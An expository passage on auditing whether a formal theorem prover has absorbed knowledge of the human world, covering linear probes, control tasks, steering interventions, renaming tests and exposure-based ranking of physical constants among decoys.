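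A probe with 513 adjustable numbers may fit its examples by memorising them, so the auditor tests it on examples not used to fit it. A high score on these examples means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label.

### Human concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes to AlphaZero's network at many stages of its million-step training run. The network starts with random weights. It estimates who will win from a position and which moves are worth considering, and a tree search uses these estimates to choose moves as AlphaZero plays against itself. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games.

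A program had to be able to compute each concept for any position. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores a position by combining separate measures, such as material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility, threats and king safety. They programmed another 116 themselves. Some of these were simple, such as whether a player is in check, and many described patterns of pawns.

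The network has 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations, or 256 per square of the board. The test positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human play. For concepts with a numerical value, McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a probe could not do well by always giving the same answer. They also penalized the size of the weights, which made each probe rely on a small part of the block.

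They scored the numerical concepts with r², which compares the probe's errors with those of a rule that always guesses the average value:

r² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that 50 per cent correct counts as 0 and 100 per cent as 1.

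For comparison, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw encoding of the board and to the network at step 0, before training. They also replaced the concept values with random numbers, and the probes for these scored zero everywhere, according to the journal version of the study (2022).

Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score for a position. Their predictions began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps r² after ten blocks was above 0.75. Many other concepts became easier to predict from around 32,000 steps. One was whether the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn, so the network was apparently computing something about the opponent's possible moves. A second training run gave similar results.

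For a few other concepts, mostly about pawns, probe scores stayed close to zero in every block. Others were easy to predict from the board position alone. In well-trained networks, threats and two measures of material were most predictable in the early blocks and much less so in the later ones, so an auditor who probed only the last layer would have missed them.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the number of each type of piece on each side. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values, but after 128,000 training steps, the weights for each piece in the prediction had settled near them.

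A block computes its activations entirely from its input, so they cannot contain more information about the position than the input does. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image and an encrypted copy of it, which contain the same information although only one is easy to read. A probe measures how easily a simple formula can extract the information, and training made many human concepts much easier to extract.

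### Concepts that people lack

AlphaZero also seems to have learned things about chess that people did not know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts without using human labels. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations along which the preferred line scored at least as high as a worse line at every step:

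v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same step of the preferred line and the worse line, and v · z is the weighted sum that a linear probe would compute. Among the directions that met these conditions, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

The researchers then kept only directions that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, so another AI system had to improve at the relevant positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, so they passed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered fewer directions than the human games in the raw input but more in two of the late layers, so the researchers searched those layers for concepts that human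 games lacked.

After studying positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, four top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves in such positions more often than before. The sample was small, and agreement with AlphaZero only indirectly measures whether they had grasped a concept. In one example, most players would press their attack on the enemy king, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them.

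### What a familiar concept shows about a prover

The rules of chess make a queen worth far more than a knight, so people and AlphaZero both learned this. A probe can therefore find a human concept in a network trained without human games, if the task makes the concept useful.

The same will happen with mathematics. A prover trained on group theory should develop something that a probe for symmetry would detect, since groups describe symmetry. A probe for conserved quantities is also likely to succeed. Suppose the problem is whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the answer is no. Placing a domino never changes the difference between the numbers of uncovered black and white squares, just as energy stays the same in an isolated physical system. A prover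 that finds such arguments must be able to represent quantities that do not change, but this ability is not evidence that it contains knowledge about energy.

Repeating the training with other seeds would not settle where a concept came from. Runs that differ only in their seed have the same training data, so a concept that appears in all of them could come from a leak in those data rather than from the task. In AlphaZero, the concepts were similar between runs, while some habits of play were not. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as much. McGrath and colleagues note that the two replies are about equally good in theory.

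The chess studies give an auditor one reason for optimism, which is that people can read parts of a network even if it did not learn from people. If a prover did represent something about its users, a probe might well find it, provided the auditor had suitable labels.

### Probes that memorise

A probe can also succeed because of its own flexibility. Suppose an auditor labels 200 proof states by coin toss and fits a probe to 512 activations. The probe has to satisfy 200 equations of the form g(z) = c, and it has 513 numbers to adjust. Unless the activations line up in a special way, exact solutions exist and form a family with 513 − 200 = 313 dimensions. The probe will then get all 200 labels right in training, even though they are random.

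If the auditor then tosses coins for 1,000 held-out proof states, the same probe will get about 500 right, because the tosses don't depend on the activations. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16, so the score will nearly always fall between 47 and 53 per cent. A probe for a real property would have much the same training score, but if it got 80 per cent of the same held-out states right, the auditor could be confident that it had found something in the activations.

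The chess probes were much less prone to this problem. Each had 16,385 parameters and as many as 100,000 positions to fit, so it could not have matched random values exactly even in training.

Held-out tests can still mislead an auditor who runs many of them. Probing for 209 concepts in 20 blocks takes 4,180 probes. If each were tested on only 100 held-out items with labels set by coin toss, about one probe would score 68 per cent or more by luck. The auditor should confirm any such score on fresh examples.

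Held-out tests can also mislead when the same items appear in the training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Most words in the held-out sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can do well by identifying each word and giving it the label it usually had in training, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

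Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and fitted the same kind of probe to these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table compares linear probes with probes that add a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can learn more complicated formulas.

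| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the more complicated probe scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than the simpler one on the real task but was far better at learning random labels. Its high score is therefore much weaker evidence about the network. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during fitting, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help.

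The last row comes from layers that Hewitt and Liang left at random values, on top of ELMo's trained word representations. A probe on these layers scored 96.3 per cent, almost as high as the probe on ELMo's second layer. The selectivities suggest that the probe on the untrained layers depended more on recognising words, while the probe on the second layer used something the network had learned from context. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might conclude that training had taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech.

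Probing experiments on a prover also need an untrained network with the same architecture as a baseline, because random layers mix their inputs in many ways and a probe may find a useful combination by chance. If symbol names such as `nat` reach the network one character at a time, even an untrained network's activations will encode their spelling. A probe could then separate English names from meaningless ones even if the prover had learned no English.

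Suppose an auditor labels each symbol in a set of formal proofs by whether people first studied the idea because of its use in physics. Symbols recur in proofs as words do in English, so a probe could simply memorise the labels of a few hundred symbols. The auditor could measure this by giving each symbol a fixed random label and training a probe to predict it, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. A stricter test would exclude every test symbol from the probe's training data.

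*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving words random labels may create a fairly trivial task, unlike natural language, for which the best model only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity was misleading. A method that gets labels from a language model by prompting it scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, and its selectivity of 19.80 points made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity was misleading because it relies on the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

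*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures how briefly the labels can be described using the activations. A probe that memorises its labels needs a long description, so it does badly even if its accuracy is high. This also avoids tuning each probe for selectivity. An auditor could report both measures, and should be suspicious of a result that depends on which one is used.

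### Whether the network uses the information

A good probe score shows only a correlation. McGrath and colleagues warn that a network may represent something that usually accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself, and that probing cannot distinguish the two. The usual remedy is to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

The simplest intervention removes the probe's direction from the activations. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the auditor replaces the activations z with z − (z · u)u. This changes nothing else in the layer, but the probe now gives the same output for every input. The auditor then compares the prover's performance with its performance after removing a random direction instead. If removing u lowers performance far more, the prover was probably using information encoded along u. The auditor can also add a multiple of u and see whether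 the prover behaves as if the property had become stronger.

Such results can be hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen would leave the king in check, so changing facts about the queen on the board also changes other facts. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then mean little.

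An intervention that has no effect on proofs would not show that a prover lacks knowledge of people either, since the prover may encode such knowledge without using it in proofs.

The closest published work on a formal prover uses this kind of intervention to improve performance. Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, began with pairs of prompts for the same proof step, one purely formal and one with an explanation in English. They kept about 7,400 pairs for which the model gave two different valid answers. In selected layers, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, which gave a direction associated with informal reasoning. During proof search, they added 0.8 times this direction to the activations.

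Kirtania and Iyer tested the method on three models with 7 billion parameters each, using miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems. Steering raised the success rate of Llemma from 26.6 to 28.1 per cent (about 4 more problems), that of InternLM2 from 28.7 to 32.4 per cent (about 9 more), and that of InternLM2.5-StepProver from 48.2 to 66.4 per cent (about 44 more). It had almost no effect on a harder set of 657 university competition problems, where StepProver solved seven instead of six and InternLM2 solved four with or without steering. They also tried steering in random directions and concluded that the gains did not come from noise.

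This shows that directions inside existing provers can connect English reasoning to formal proof, which is unsurprising because all three models learned from human text before or during their mathematical training. It is also unclear what the direction represents, because the two prompts in each pair differ in length, in whether they contain English, and in their reasoning. The steered models also wrote more natural-language comments, and they sometimes found a valid proof even when the informal reasoning was wrong.

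A similar experiment could test a prover that was supposedly trained without any English. The auditor would add English comments to one set of proof states and the same comments with their letters shuffled to another set, then compute the direction between the prover's average activations on the two sets. In a clean prover, adding this direction to the activations should have no more effect than adding a random direction of the same length. If it reliably changed the proofs in a way that random directions did not, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the prover had some knowledge of English. The test should run only on a frozen copy because it exposes the prover to English text.

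### When a probe finds nothing

An audit will often end with a probe that scores at chance, which does not prove that the network lacks the information. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small network to divide whole numbers modulo 97 (keeping only remainders after division by 97). They gave it an output stage more complicated than a weighted sum. The network answered about 95 per cent of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations managed only about 20 per cent, so the activations clearly held information that the probe could not fully extract. The linear probe did succeed in some runs, where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

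Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary language models give less cause for concern. The final stage of these models computes weighted sums, so a linear formula must be able to recover any feature that reaches the output through it. Most provers built on the same architecture should share this property. The argument does not cover knowledge that never affects the output, which an auditor might worry about in a prover that has only had to prove theorems.

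A more flexible probe brings back the problem of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer were more accurate than simpler ones at predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, so the simpler probes probably missed some grammatical information. The flexible probes were also very good at learning random labels. An auditor can use both kinds, but should require much stronger evidence before trusting a positive result from the flexible one.

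The auditor also needs to know that a probe would have detected hidden knowledge if the prover had any. Running the probe on AlphaProof could provide a rough check, and running it on a prover that is identical except for a known leak would provide a closer one.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of methods for studying the mechanisms inside neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. They discuss the causal limits of probes, and they list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks these methods pose for AI safety. In an audit, finding nothing could create false confidence as easily as a striking discovery could.

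### Choosing labels for a prover

Every chess concept in the AlphaZero study was a function of the board position, so it could be present in one position and absent in another, and a probe could learn to distinguish the two. Many facts about the world do not vary with the input in this way. The statement that people exist is true for every proof state, so every example would have the same label and the probe would have nothing to fit. To probe for such knowledge, an auditor has to find formal inputs that a prover with the knowledge would process differently.

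The inputs must also match in every respect that matters to mathematics. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shows how to check this. It used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting where a state came from. To rule this out, the study fitted control probes after shuffling the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

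A test for a prover could use numbers that people have measured or defined. The speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second, which depends on both physics and the human choice of units. The auditor would pair it with a number of no significance, such as 299,702,368, and put both into formal statements of the same shape. The two numbers have the same length, the same first four digits, and the same remainders when divided by each prime up to 13. The digits need matching because measured quantities begin with 1 much more often than with 9, so a probe could otherwise separate real quantities from random numbers by their first digits.

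With 400 such pairs, the auditor could fit a probe on 200 and test how often it picked the real quantity in the other 200. On a clean prover, the probe should score about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a score above 60 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance. A control probe, fitted after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, should also score about 50 per cent. The auditor could repeat the test on an untrained network to check whether the numbers themselves still differed in some way the auditor had missed.

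Success in this test would suggest that the prover had learned real quantities, perhaps from a file of physical constants in its training data, but it would not show that the prover had learned what they measure. Searching the training data for the same numbers would take less work and should come first. The probe would be useful mainly when some of the data came from an environment that nobody fully recorded.

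Provers whose searches end after a fixed number of seconds need a different test, because they might learn which proof states their hardware processes slowly. An auditor could measure how long many states take to process on the training hardware and on a different type of machine that the prover had never used. Large expressions will be slow on both, so a probe could predict either set of times from mathematics alone. If the probe predicted the times on the training hardware better than those on the other machine, after allowing for the noise in each set of measurements, that would be evidence of a leak.

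Each of these tests is designed to detect one kind of leak that someone has already imagined. A prover might have learned something else, such as that many of its problems come from school examinations, or something about its developers that has never occurred to them. Even when testing for a known concept, the choice of examples can affect the result. In an earlier version of their chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) cite research in which different sets of examples led to inconsistent conclusions about a model's concepts.

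Methods that do not need labels can widen the search, but someone still has to interpret the results. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations of each block in AlphaZero into 36 recurring patterns, or 720 in all. Some tracked diagonal moves or counted the opponent's pieces that could reach a square. Most of the patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained, even though the researchers included a former world champion and could draw on centuries of chess theory. No comparable body of theory describes how a system that has seen only formal mathematics would represent the people who use it.

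## The Natural Number Game with its names removed

One behavioural test is to remove the words from a set of problems and see whether the prover does worse. The best example used language models that had read a great deal of human text, so it shows what results such a test gives when the models certainly have knowledge of the world.

### Renaming arithmetic

The Natural Number Game is a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from the Peano axioms, and it supplied ten of Minimo's test problems. Its theorems have readable names, such as `add_comm` for the theorem that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled the names to find out whether language models reason their way to proofs or match familiar words to proofs they have seen.

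The test has 68 problems, from simple addition to advanced multiplication. A noise level λ sets how badly a program garbles the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. The program replaces each character with a random one with probability

P = λ^2.5

It also inserts characters with probability 0.4P and deletes them with probability 0.3P, which keeps the names at roughly their original length. Li used six levels of λ: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Because of the exponent, names remain partly legible at more of these levels. At λ = 0.2, P is about 0.018, so an eight-character name has an 87 per cent chance of having no characters replaced. At λ = 0.6, P is about 0.28 and the chance falls to 7 per cent. At λ = 1, nothing of the original name is left.

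Each model received the garbled axioms and definitions, the theorems from earlier in the game, a list of permitted Lean commands and a goal. It returned a plan in ordinary language and a proof, which Lean checked. Each model made five attempts per theorem at each level, for a total of 2,040 proofs.

Li tested five models from 2024 and 2025, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as general models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a reasoning model specialised in Lean. The table gives p-values. A p-value here is the probability of differences between noise levels at least as large as those observed if the noise had no effect.

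| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for solving time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, accuracy fell for the two general models but not for the three reasoning models, and all five became slower. Li concludes that the general models rely on matching words and that the reasoning models "maintain the same accuracy" without the names.

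The second conclusion is too strong. Data with a p-value above 0.05 are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a moderate one. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80 per cent with the original names and 77 per cent with random ones. Each level has 340 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, the difference between two levels would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a comparison would miss the drop about five times in six. The real test is somewhat more sensitive, because a model proves some theorems nearly every time and others never, which reduces chance variation. But GPT-5's p-value of 0.0863 is hardly evidence that renaming has no effect on GPT-5, and the value is not far from GPT-4o's 0.0242. With five models under test, a cautious statistician would lower the threshold to 0.01, and then only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would show a clear loss of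 accuracy.

To show that renaming does not matter, an auditor should decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, then collect enough attempts to rule out a drop of that size. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the drop is less than two points is more useful than reporting that it was not significant, which may only mean that the test was small.

The slowdown is better established but harder to interpret. Li suggests that models without familiar names must search harder or rebuild the context internally. But a tokenizer usually splits a random string into more pieces than an English word, so the models had more tokens to process and generate, even if familiarity made no difference. Li also timed each query from sending it to receiving the reply, which includes any delay on the company's servers. A cleaner experiment would use new names with the same number of tokens as the old ones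 and run the models on a machine the auditor controls.

Partly garbled names sometimes did more harm than fully random ones. Li attributes this to leftover clues distracting a model from the structure of the problem. Removing only the most obvious words from training data may therefore not reduce the influence of names in proportion to the number of words removed.

### What renaming leaves in place

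Suppose a garbled problem contains an object `q`, an operation `k` on one object, and an operation `m` on two, with these axioms:

m(x, q) = x

m(x, k(y)) = k(m(x, y))

Anyone who has studied the Peano axioms will recognise `q` as zero, `k` as "the next number" and `m` as addition. Li acknowledges that a model might do the same, and reports that none of the five models tried to translate the symbols back or mentioned Peano in its answers. This is weak evidence that they missed the resemblance, because a model can use a resemblance without writing about it. The prompts also contained ordinary language and left Lean's own commands, including `induction`, unchanged.

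A simple program can match problems by their structure. *LeanTutor* (2026), a project to build an automatic tutor for mathematical proof, describes a way to compare proof states from the same game. It replaces each variable with a label for its position in the list of variables, so two states that differ only in their variable names become identical. This takes only a few lines of code, so an auditor should assume that a capable prover can recognize problems that have been disguised more thoroughly.

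Renaming is only one way to change a problem without changing its mathematics. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) define "success invariance", which they note is a stronger property than robustness to renaming. It requires a prover to have the same probability of proving any two equivalent statements.

To test the standard, they produced 5,726 rewritten versions of the 488 problems in the full miniF2F collection. One rewrite turns x² + 4x + 4 < 20 into (x + 2)² < 20 and swaps the two sides of the conclusion. Some rewrites also rename the variables. Lean checked a proof that each version is logically equivalent to the original.

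Every prover tested did worse on a randomly chosen rewrite than on the original. With eight attempts per problem and no reasoning before answering, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 fell from 78.4 to 71.1 per cent on one half of the collection and from 61.7 to 59.7 per cent on the other. With reasoning switched on and a single attempt, it fell from 67.4 to 62.7 per cent and from 58.0 to 53.4 per cent. The model family that showed no significant loss in Li's test is therefore still sensitive to how people phrase a problem.

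The first half of the collection is the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Olejniczak and colleagues take the larger drop on this half as a sign that the prover depends on forms its developers selected for. If they are right, we can learn something about a prover's history just by comparing its success rates on exposed and unexposed problems. The evidence is weak, however, because the gap almost disappeared when the model reasoned first.

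In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the definitions as well as the names. They took 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many standard objects in its own way. They then restated each exercise using definitions from Mathlib, the library most provers train on. People experienced in Lean checked the pairs and corrected 33 of the restatements. Across five provers or settings, the success rate averaged 26 percentage points lower on Tao's version. The strongest, Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters, proved 109 exercises with Mathlib's definitions and 74 with Tao's, given 128 attempts at each.

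Part of this gap may come from the extra definitions a prover has to read in Tao's version. The rest shows how strongly a prover can depend on the conventions of its training library. Those conventions reflect human taste, but a prover can depend on them without knowing that mathematicians exist. A prover trained on a library written by another species would presumably struggle with Mathlib in the same way.

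### What a renaming test measures

A renaming test measures how much a prover relies on names. For an audit of world knowledge, this quantity can mislead in both directions.

A prover can rely on names without knowing any English. Minimo trained on files that call the type of whole numbers `nat`. If an auditor replaced `nat` with `xqz`, Minimo might well do worse, simply because `xqz` was not in its training files. It would do equally badly if it had trained on `xqz` and were then tested on `nat`.

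The opposite error is more serious. A prover that handles new names perfectly may still contain a great deal of knowledge about the world. The model in *Names Don't Matter* (2026) runs a parallel copy of its computation for each interchangeable symbol and averages the copies. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, so the model gives the same answer with the new names. This follows mathematically from the design, whatever the training data contain. Such a model would pass every test that renames those symbols, even if it had memorised the boiling point of water, because the renaming leaves digits unchanged.

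Developers can also reduce the sensitivity through training. *EvolProver* (2025) describes a prover trained on many equivalent versions of its problems. On a set of inequalities, the prover proved 52.2 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the transformed versions, a ratio of 65 per cent. Olejniczak and colleagues measured a ratio of 54 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with the same number of attempts. Training on varied wording makes a model less sensitive to wording without removing anything else it has learned.

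Renaming would be more informative if it compared correct names with swapped ones. An auditor could take a prover trained on meaningless symbols and give it new definitions of addition and multiplication under the names `add` and `mul`. The names would be correct in half the problems and swapped in the other half. Both versions contain the same strings and the same mathematics, so a prover that knew no English should do equally well on them. If it did better when `add` meant addition, it would have learned something about the word. This proposed test still shows the prover English words. It works because the two versions differ only in how well they fit human usage, a principle that also applies to tests without words.

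### Ignorance or incompetence

Before applying that principle, an auditor has to consider why a prover failed a test of world knowledge. The prover may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be unable to use it on that task. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, studied this more general problem in AI agents that do office work.

The researchers built fifteen tasks whose correct answers depend on private conventions. In one, an agent has to work out the cost of a product from its parts, and the fictional company adds 12 per cent for overheads at each level of assembly. A capable agent that hasn't been told this rule can choose a reasonable rate but can't work out the right one. They put the conventions in a short document and gave agents byte-for-byte identical instructions with and without it.

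Claude Opus 4.8 passed 51 of 75 trials with the document and none of 75 without it. On the costing task, the researchers also tried a nearly identical false document that changed three conventions, including the overhead rate, which became 15 per cent. The agent passed all five trials with the true document and none with the false one. Its success therefore depended on what the document said, not merely on the presence of a helpful-looking file.

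Opus failed three tasks even with the document, so we can't infer anything about what the agent knows from its failure on those tasks without the document.

A second system, Qwen3.6-Plus running in different agent software, passed only 17 of 75 trials with the document, and none of the ten on two of the tasks. Tian and colleagues then put the document and the data for those two tasks into a simple conversation with no files to find and no tools to operate. In all 20 conversations, Qwen restated every convention correctly and produced the right answer. It could interpret the conventions, so its earlier failures probably came from handling files and tools or from the required output format.

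The samples are small. Zero passes in five trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 per cent, by the 95 per cent interval that Tian and colleagues report. They also ran an automated search for accidental clues on only nine of the fifteen tasks. Still, auditors of a prover could use their design as a control. They would run each test with the fact withheld, with the true fact supplied as a premise, and with a false version supplied. If the prover cannot use the fact even when it is in the premises, it lacks the necessary skill, so its failure with the fact withheld is not evidence that it doesn't know the fact.

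### A rule for tests without language

Unlike most test questions, questions about the private conventions in these tasks have several reasonable answers, and a solver cannot identify the correct one by skill alone. A test of a prover's world knowledge needs questions of the same kind, but about our world instead of the fictional company.

Besides chance, a prover's choice between alternatives can be influenced by mathematics or by information about the world. Mathematically, one alternative may be provable, shorter, more symmetrical or more like the statements in the prover's training data. If the alternatives differ mathematically, the auditor cannot tell which influence led to the choice. If they don't, mathematical skill gives the prover no reason to prefer the true one, since theorems hold whatever the world is like, so a reliable preference for it must come from leaked information about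 the world.

The alternatives in each test must therefore be equally acceptable as mathematics and differ only in which one is true of our world.

Many tempting questions break the rule. One is to ask a prover to complete a theorem about curved space and see whether it arrives at Einstein's equations. Those equations are mathematically distinctive, and a strong geometer could find them attractive without having heard of gravity. A puzzle about coins and weights also breaks the rule, because its answer follows from the premises.

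### One constant among 1,024

Measured numbers are the easiest material for a test that follows the rule. The proton is about 1836.15267 times as heavy as the electron. This ratio does not depend on the choice of units, and no known theorem yields it. An auditor could write its digits as the whole number 183,615,267 and hide it among 1,023 decoys.

The decoys should match the true number in digits and remainders, as in the probing test with the speed of light. Suppose they all have nine digits, start with 183, and leave the same remainders as the true number when divided by 2, 3, 5 and 7. About 4,760 numbers meet these conditions, and the auditor draws the decoys from them at random.

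To prompt the prover for one of the numbers, the auditor can then ask for a proof that some whole number lies between 183,000,000 and 184,000,000. Naming any example proves this, and all 1,024 candidates work equally well. The auditor calculates the probability that the prover assigns to each candidate by multiplying the probabilities of its successive digits, then ranks the candidates from most to least probable. The auditor does this rather than let the prover pick an example because the prover would probably choose a simple one, such as 183,000,001.

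Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a measure for such rankings, which they used to find out whether language models had memorised secrets in their training text. They call it exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

With 1,024 candidates, exposure runs from 0 to 10 bits. If the prover has no information about the true number, and that number is exchangeable with the decoys (no more likely than any of them to land in a given place), then the true number is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,024. The table shows how often such a prover would match or beat a given result by luck.

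| Rank of the true number | Exposure in bits | Chance of this rank or better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 in 128 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 512 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,024 | 0 | certain |

A rank of 1 is strong evidence of a leak, but not proof. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the constant leaked, and that a leak would certainly rank it first. Seeing it ranked first should raise the auditor's estimate of a leak to about 91 per cent.

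Ranking can reveal knowledge that a prover would never show in its output. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a small language model was trained on text that included the sentence "The random number is 281265017". When asked to continue the sentence, the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so a user who always took the most likely digit would not have recovered the number. Yet the true number ranked first among a billion possibilities. In a larger example, Google's email-completion system, a random phrase that appeared 10,000 times in the training data reached an exposure of about 10 bits, but the system was still very unlikely to write it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same measure on more recent language models and also compares probabilities, because this can detect slight memorisation that does not appear in generated text.

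Exposure depends on the list of candidates, so 10 bits from two different lists may not be equal evidence of knowledge. It also has a ceiling, so a number that narrowly comes first gets the same 10 bits as one that comes first by a wide margin. Carlini and colleagues got around the ceiling by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of the other candidates and estimating how far out on it the true one lay.

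The control from the previous study is easy to add here. The auditor adds a premise that mentions 183,615,267 and checks that this number rises to the top of the list, then does the same with a decoy. If the ranking hardly changes, the prover does not use numbers from the premises in its choices, and a low rank in the original test would be weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

### Numbers that mathematicians like

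Carlini and colleagues drew the true number at random before putting it in the training data, so they could be sure that it and the alternatives were exchangeable. For a real constant such as the mass of the proton, the auditor has to assume exchangeability, because the true value was not drawn at random from the auditor's list. That assumption can fail in several ways.

Round numbers are the most obvious source of error. A prover trained on many formal statements has probably seen 1,000 more often than 1,013, so it may favour any constant that ends in zeros. People define some quantities as round numbers and often round the others, as when they give the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second. The test should therefore give each constant enough digits to look like any other number, or use decoys that are just as round.

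Whether a number is round depends on the base. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, but a prover trained on decimal numerals will learn to favour 1,000 from the numerals alone. An auditor who finds this preference learns only that the training data used base ten, which they already knew. Changing the base is more useful for checking a positive result. If a prover recognises 183,615,267 in decimal but not in binary, it has probably memorised the digits and may not represent the quantity.

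Small numbers from human conventions are less useful for testing a prover's knowledge of humans than they seem. The 12 months in a year, 24 hours in a day, 60 minutes in an hour and 360 degrees in a circle are all highly composite numbers, meaning that each has more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 60 has twelve divisors, while 59 and 61 have two each. People may well have chosen such numbers because they are easy to divide. Training on divisibility could lead a prover to favour them for the same reason, so a preference for 60 over its neighbours is no evidence that the prover has any knowledge of clocks.

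The auditor can again use an untrained network and several clean runs to find unforeseen traps. If the true number tends to rank near the top in those too, the auditor needs new decoys.

Running many tests produces lucky successes here, as it does with probes. If the auditor repeats the procedure for 200 constants, with separate decoys for each, a prover without the hidden knowledge has an 18 per cent chance of ranking at least one of them first by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, the auditor would need about 4,096 candidates per constant and would count only a first place, worth 12 bits. The auditor should also write down the list of constants before looking at the results, because someone who tries constants until one succeeds has run more tests than the report will show.

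Many tests together can also detect knowledge too faint for any single test to reveal. If the prover knew nothing about the constants, the average exposure over many of them should be about 1.44 bits. With 200 constants, the average would rarely exceed 1.65 bits. An average of 2 bits would be strong evidence that something about physics had leaked, even if no constant came first in its own list.

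### Two further designs

The following designs and the ranking of the proton's mass ratio are proposals. None appears to have been tried on a prover.

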